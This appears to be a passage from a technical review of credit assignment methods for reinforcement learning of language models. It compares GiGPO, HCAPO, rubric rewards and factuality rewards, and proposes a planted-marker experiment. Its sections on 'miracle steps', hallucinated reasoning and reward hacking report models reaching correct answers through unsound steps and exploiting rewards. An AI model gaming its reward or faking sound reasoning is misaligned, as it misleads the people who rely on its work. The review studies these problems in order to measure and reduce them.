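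With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 90.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 72.8% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised the WebShop rate to 75.2%. GiGPO's extra calculations took about half a second in a six-minute training iteration.

More than 65% of the distinct states in ALFWorld occurred more than once, partly because the agent got stuck in loops early in training. In more complex environments, states may rarely repeat exactly, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that GiGPO then reduces to GRPO. GiGPO may therefore help least in the long, open-ended tasks where finer credit seems most necessary.

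### Credit in hindsight

Another approach uses the final result to reconsider each earlier action. If success was likelier after an action, that action should be more common among successful attempts than among all attempts. Bayes' rule makes this exact when rewards are right or wrong:

$$\rho = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

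If an action raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%, $\rho$ is 2. If it makes no difference, $\rho$ is 1.

*GraphHCA* (2026) explains that the original method trained a separate model to estimate the probability in the first numerator. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead add the successful outcome to the agent's prompt and rescore its actions. Their method, HCAPO, divides each action's score by the average score of all actions in the same attempt. It then multiplies the final reward by this ratio, normalises the product and adds the result to GRPO's advantage.

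That average is a poor substitute for the action's original probability. Suppose two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, whether or not the prompt mentions success. Both true ratios are 1, but HCAPO would calculate them as 1.33 and 0.67. It can therefore reward an action for being predictable. He et al. found a related problem in reasoning text, where telling a model the outcome mostly changed words that were easy to replace.

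HCAPO also removes negative hindsight credit from successful attempts but keeps it in failed ones. Harmless actions that it scores as dispensable therefore get negative credit on average, as unlikely tokens do under TACO, and this changes the objective.

This penalty may help agents take fewer needless steps. In WebShop, attempts averaged about 5.8 steps with HCAPO and 7.8 with GRPO. The researchers also report fewer "redundant" actions, but they define these by the same hindsight score that training uses, so the shorter attempts are better evidence. With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, close to GiGPO's results. The rescoring took about 8% of training time.

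### What a record of attempts can reveal

GiGPO and HCAPO both infer an action's effect from completed attempts. Zhang's survey includes two results on when such an inference is possible.

The first concerns restoring the exact state before an action. Run the original action $a$ from there, restore the state again and run an alternative $a'$. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of

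$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a']$$

for that set of restored states. Both branches must use the same policy afterwards, the same time limit and scorer, and the same rules for randomness. A different alternative action or a different later policy would define a different effect.

The branches being compared have to start from the same relevant state, including any files, logins and server data. Feeding the earlier text back into the model restores none of these. Restoring a software environment can take seconds to minutes, and some actions, such as posting a message, can't be undone. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed.

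The second result is that without restoration or further assumptions, a record of text, actions and rewards may not show even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose the record shows the same checkout page before every choice but omits whether the agent is signed in, which it is half the time. When signed in, the agent presses "Pay". When signed out, it presses "Guest checkout". It succeeds every time. Two different worlds would produce this record:

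| | Signed in, Pay | Signed in, Guest | Signed out, Pay | Signed out, Guest | Average effect of Pay over Guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | +1/2 |
| World 2 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | −1/2 |

The record contains only the first and last combinations, which are identical in both worlds. In World 1, Pay always works and Guest works half the time, while in World 2 the reverse is true. More attempts of the same kind would not distinguish the two worlds, but restoring the signed-in state and pressing "Guest checkout" would.

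The example works because the agent's choice depends on something missing from the record. If the record contains everything the model read, the model's choice given that text is random. Comparing enough attempts with identical text would reveal the average effect of an action, as long as the model sometimes takes each action. The result therefore doesn't undermine the ordinary policy gradient.

It matters more for methods that match attempts on less information. In a long task, two attempts rarely share their whole history, so a method may match them only on the current page. Earlier history can then influence both the agent's choice and its chance of success, as the login does here. HCAPO has a different weakness, since its credit depends on the model's beliefs about what leads to success.

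### More attempts instead of finer credit

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome rewards only appear to fail on long tasks because developers collect too few attempts. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ contains both results is

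$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

If a task has a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues therefore use larger groups and keep the hardest tasks. They also train only on fresh samples, weight all of the agent's tokens equally and penalise movement away from the original model. They reward only complete success, because partial credit can encourage progress in the wrong direction.

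With this approach, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the top of the public leaderboard for AppWorld in February 2026. AppWorld tests agents on everyday digital tasks that take dozens of turns. The model completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks, more than 50 points above its starting level. The same principles raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on a software repair benchmark by 16.6 points.

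These results show that one reward per attempt can be enough for long tasks. They don't show that this approach uses the least compute, since extra attempts also use compute, and the leaderboard's other entries used different models and procedures. The formula also applies less directly to Fine Cut, where attempts rarely all tie because they get graded scores. Larger groups might still help there by averaging out credit noise, but Zhao and colleagues didn't vary group size in their outcome-reward runs, which all used eight attempts per task.

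## Do spurious behaviours fall, or does only accuracy rise?

Most of the gains described so far are in accuracy. The main results for VinePPO, TACO and counterfactual masking, for example, are all final-answer scores. Accuracy can rise without a spurious behaviour becoming rarer. Suppose a model improves from 40 to 50 correct answers out of 100, and a fifth of its correct answers contain an invalid step both before and after training. The number of correct answers with an invalid step then rises from eight to ten.

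To show that finer credit assignment removes a spurious behaviour, researchers have to count how often the behaviour occurs. They also have to keep the reward's criteria the same, or they can't tell whether a change came from the finer credit or from different criteria. Several studies meet the first condition, but very few of those described here meet both.

### Correct answers reached by unjustified jumps

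Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on final answers. Four annotators examined 680 of its solutions and found six kinds of unsound reasoning behind correct answers. In one kind, the "miracle step", the model works through confused or invalid steps and then writes the right expression without deriving it. In one solution, the model tried two pairs of functions that failed, stated the correct pair, tested it only for *n* = 1 and gave it as the answer.

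The model may have memorised some of these answers. When the researchers made it answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. If the model remembers the answer, exact credit for the outcome reward would reinforce the jump to it, just as it would reinforce the false statement in the face-mask problem.

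Mang and colleagues instead changed what the reward measured. For each problem, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme that required explicit links between steps and checks of any conditions. A smaller reward model learned to apply these schemes, and its score replaced the outcome reward while the other training settings stayed the same. Although the schemes refer to individual steps, the reward model gives the whole solution one score from 0 to 10, so the reward still does not separate good steps from bad ones.

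| Flaw in a correct answer | Trained on outcomes | Trained on marking schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked condition, such as dividing by a possible zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Errors that don't affect the answer became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more room for mistakes. One problem applies the same three operations to a point six times and asks where the point started. The outcome-trained model mistook each operation for a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right, because any two rounds return a point to where it was. The other model proved this fact and solved the problem soundly, then made an error in an unnecessary final check.

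The researchers also measured the share of 2024 AIME problems that each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. This share rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. When the reasoning also had to be sound, it rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, a gain of about 11 of the 30 problems. One sound attempt is enough to count, so the measure doesn't show how the model usually reasons.

Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores that the reward model learned from and judged the final reasoning. Human checkers found its judgements accurate and not biased towards the new model, but Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of the marking schemes from the benefit of a strong teacher. They also argue that the model wasn't earning reward by writing more, because longer answers were less often correct. This is weak evidence, since harder problems tend to produce both longer answers and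 more mistakes.

The finer-grained scorer, a PRM, was worse than the whole-solution scorer at identifying unsound solutions, with an F1 of 0.38 compared with 0.69. The causal importance reward that Yu and colleagues tested also improved reasoning, though it gave only one number per output.

### Checking the facts in each sentence

Models trained to reason sometimes state more falsehoods than similar models without this training. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report that DeepSeek-V3 gave truthful answers to 53.0% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so for 45.2%. They also examined 200 questions from another test, all of which V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps.

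They blame outcome rewards, partly because these rewards produce noisy updates when correct answers are rare. In their simplified model, the noise in a single update is about ten times the average update when 1% of answers are correct, and equal to it when half are. This noise explains why a model might learn slowly, but not why it would start inventing facts.

Their method, FSPO, uses a separate model to compare each sentence of the reasoning with evidence from Wikipedia. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores becomes part of the output's reward. FSPO then flips the sign of a sentence's advantage where necessary, so that supported sentences always get positive credit and contradicted ones always get negative credit.

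After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 58.4% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, up from 38.2%, and a Llama model improved from 26.4% to 41.1%. Qwen improved most on HaluEval, from 48% to 83%, but HaluEval only requires the model to pick the factual answer from two options. It therefore measures how well a model recognises falsehoods rather than how often it writes them. All of these comparisons are with the model before training.

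Li and Ng also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of finer-grained credit. They trained a model using GRPO with the same reward as FSPO, including the average factuality score, but without the change of sign for each sentence. FSPO did better on HaluEval and on maths throughout training, although they show the results only as curves.

However, changing the signs also gives factuality much more weight. In an output of ten sentences, changing one from neutral to contradicted lowers the whole-output reward by 0.1, while a correct answer is worth 1. Under FSPO, that sentence gets the output's full advantage with a negative sign, even if the answer is correct. FSPO therefore optimises a different objective, so we can't attribute its lead over GRPO to finer resolution alone.

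In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) reran FSPO on smaller reasoning models and compared it with their own method, FaithRL. The models answered questions about a supplied text, and a judge checked whether the text supported each answer. The table gives the share of supported answers, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
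|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 69.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 90.2% | 91.5% |

FSPO left both Qwen3 models within half a point of their starting scores. GRPO made the larger model worse, so FSPO did better there, but its effect on unsupported answers was close to zero in both models. On the DeepSeek model, FSPO did nearly 8 points worse than GRPO.

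When an answer is correct, FaithRL rewards each sentence of the reasoning separately for being supported by the text. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model also goes back to just before it and writes a new continuation. With the sentence rewards alone, the DeepSeek model's share of supported answers was 67.2%, about the same as before training and well below GRPO's. These rewards also encouraged correct sentences that added nothing, much as PRMs did in maths, so Nie and colleagues had to add penalties for repetition.

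The reasoning itself improved on one benchmark, where the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Under GRPO, by contrast, the DeepSeek model's answers became better supported, but more of its chains of thought contained at least one unsupported sentence.

That last measure depends heavily on the length of the chain. If each sentence has an 8% chance of being unsupported, a chain of 40 sentences has a 4% chance of containing no unsupported sentences, while a chain of five has a 66% chance. Qwen3-1.7B wrote about an eighth as much text when trained with FaithRL as when trained with GRPO, so the share of sentences that are unsupported is the safer comparison.

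To see whether false statements in the reasoning do harm, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 turn them into new questions. The untrained DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of these, although the researchers had kept only the hardest of five candidate questions each time. After training, it gave supported answers to 65.5% with FaithRL, 52.9% with GRPO and 44.5% with FSPO. Penalising false sentences was evidently not enough to prevent unsupported answers to such questions.

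Changing what the reward measures can also reduce false statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a reward that combines factual precision, detail and relevance. It lowered the rate of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks of long answers. Using existing factuality scores directly as the reward led the model to give less detailed or less relevant answers. *KnowRL* (2025) checks individual facts in the reasoning and reduced incorrect answers on a test of short factual questions by 20.3%. It also teaches the model to say "I don't know", so this reduction may not mean that the model answered more questions correctly.

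### Length, verbal habits and reward hacking

Length is easy to measure, and trainers can reduce it without finer-grained credit assignment. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales each output's reward according to its length relative to the others in its group. This cut token use by over 40% on reasoning tasks without lowering performance.

A cruder reward can shorten reasoning too much. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) reports that ShorterBetter progressively shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning until it contained no tokens. Accuracy was stable for the first 200 steps and then declined. Other researchers could use the paper's list of ten words, including "wait", "hmm" and "okay", to count verbal habits before and after training.

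*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) tested token weighting on puzzles and online shopping. Weighting made GRPO more stable and response length steadier, but length could still rise, fall or stay level. This is close to a null result for the idea that finer credit assignment reduces needless text.

Whole-output training can make irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text more common. In the long-answer experiment by Wu and colleagues, ordinary preference training greatly reduced factual errors but produced more of this text than the model wrote before reinforcement learning. Separate rewards for each kind of error avoided this increase, but they also changed the criteria for reward.

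The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists fine-grained credit as a remedy for reward hacking, citing this work. But Wu and colleagues measured toxicity and writing errors, not attempts to exploit a reward. VeriGate's check with a second PRM comes closer to measuring exploitation, but the benefit there came mainly from restricting when the step scores applied.

### Resolution or content?

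Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, varied how finely credit was assigned while keeping the reward model fixed. They trained Gemma-2-9B on human preferences in four ways: with one score for the whole answer, the score divided among sentences, different weights for the tokens within each sentence, or both sentence division and token weighting.

A judge preferred the version combining sentence and token credit in 53% of comparisons with whole-answer training, and preferred whole-answer training in 36.5%. The combined version beat sentence credit alone by a similar margin, 54.5% to 35.4%, and token credit alone by only about 49% to 42%. Token credit alone was less stable at high learning rates. Chen and colleagues mention length bias as a common problem with whole-output rewards, but their main comparisons cover preferences, reward and stability, so they don't show whether any particular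 habit became rarer.

The table summarises the principal studies. "Both" means that the resolution and the content of the reward changed together.

| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured | Effect | Was compute equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity | Resolution | Toxicity, worst of four outputs | 0.130 to 0.081 | No, more calls to the scorer |
| Mang and colleagues | Content | Miracle steps | 175 to 50 | Same settings, but longer outputs and a model as scorer |
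| Yu and colleagues | Content | Whether reasoning affects the answer | Improved at similar accuracy | No, extra scoring |
| Li and Ng | Both | Untruthful answers, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8% to 41.6% | Comparison is with the untrained model |
| Nie and colleagues | Both | Unsupported sentences behind correct answers | 21.0% to 7.5% | Comparison is with the untrained model |
| Uesato and colleagues | Both | Reasoning errors behind correct answers | 3.7% to 3.8% | No, different sampling |
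| Chen and colleagues, S2T-RLHF | Resolution | Preferences | 53% wins, 36.5% losses | Same optimisation budget, plus the cost of dividing scores |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues, VinePPO | Resolution | Accuracy | 1 to 5 points above PPO | No, but it reached PPO's accuracy sooner |

Only the toxicity experiment measured an unwanted behaviour while changing nothing but the resolution. Its result is an average over three training runs, but the model was small and the outputs were very short. None of the studies in the table measured sycophancy.

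### What credit assignment papers report

Zhang checked how 42 papers on credit assignment reported their experiments. Nearly all of them compared their method with a baseline that gives one reward per attempt (40 papers), and nearly all tested the effect of removing the new credit mechanism (39). They were less careful about budgets and chance:

| What the paper reports | Number of papers |
|---|---|
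| Same model, data and budget as the baseline | 19 |
| Only partly the same | 21 |
| A figure for the extra cost of credit assignment | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| Repeated evaluation of a single trained model | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs. Results can vary widely by chance, as they did in Mao and colleagues' runs with random rewards, so an improvement of two or three points in a single run is weak evidence. The 42 papers are not a random sample, and the counts reflect what the papers report, not how good their methods are.

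Neither the audit nor Zhang's proposed checklist for future papers covers whether researchers measured an unwanted behaviour. The checklist does include average output length, which would at least reveal padding.

### A test with a planted marker

A cleaner test would change only how finely credit is assigned. Researchers could fine-tune a model on maths solutions, a quarter of which contain a harmless sentence, such as "Let us take this calmly", inserted at random in both correct and incorrect solutions. They would then train copies of the model with the same outcome reward, assigning credit to whole outputs, steps or tokens depending on the copy, and count how often the sentence appears in new solutions.

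The researchers would first have to check that the marker is harmless by completing the same partial solutions with and without it. Even a neutral sentence could lower the success rate if it pushed long solutions past the length limit. Zhang adds that a valid comparison needs the same model, data, optimiser, number of attempts and answer checker, and a plan for measuring uncertainty. Training should also use fresh samples and leave out clipping and division by length, because their biases could change how often the marker appears on their own.

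Under these conditions, the marker's log-odds should not change on average at any resolution, but they should vary more between runs with whole-output credit. One run per method would provide almost no evidence of this difference. Roughly 18 runs per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the spread at the 5% significance level. Planting several different markers in each model could reduce the number of runs needed.

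The researchers should compare log-odds instead of raw frequencies. Suppose the marker starts at 25%, and its log-odds rise by 1 in half of the runs and fall by 1 in the other half. Its frequency becomes 48% in the first group and 11% in the second, an average of 29%, so noise alone would make the marker appear to have grown more common.

Researchers should also count how often the marker appears in new outputs instead of inferring its growth from the credit it received. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* reports that the probabilities of nearly half of all tokens moved in the opposite direction to their output's advantage, because updates to different tokens interact.

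Comparing the methods at equal compute could change the result. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time, and resampling cuts each output in five places and runs nine continuations from each cut. This roughly halves the noise in a useless sentence's credit, but the model has to generate about 23 times as much text. Spending the same amount of text on larger groups with whole-output credit would reduce the noise almost fivefold. Larger groups could therefore control the drift better than resampling, although training on the extra outputs also takes compute. An accurate critic that takes little compute would have a better chance of outperforming larger groups.

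The test would be more informative with two further versions of the marker. In one, the reward is slightly higher when the marker appears, as OpenAI's reward may have been for goblins. In the other, the marker tends to appear after steps that already ensure the right answer, as "which completes the proof" does.

| Marker | Whole-output credit | Finer credit for the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the reward | No average change, wide spread | No average change, narrow spread |
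| Earns a bonus | Average rises, wide spread | Average rises, narrow spread |
| Follows success without causing it | No average change, wide spread | No average change with resampling, but a possible rise with a learned critic |

If the harmless marker became rarer on average under a finer method, that method would be penalising it for something other than its effect on the reward. TACO would probably penalise a marker that the model rarely writes, because it penalises unlikely tokens.
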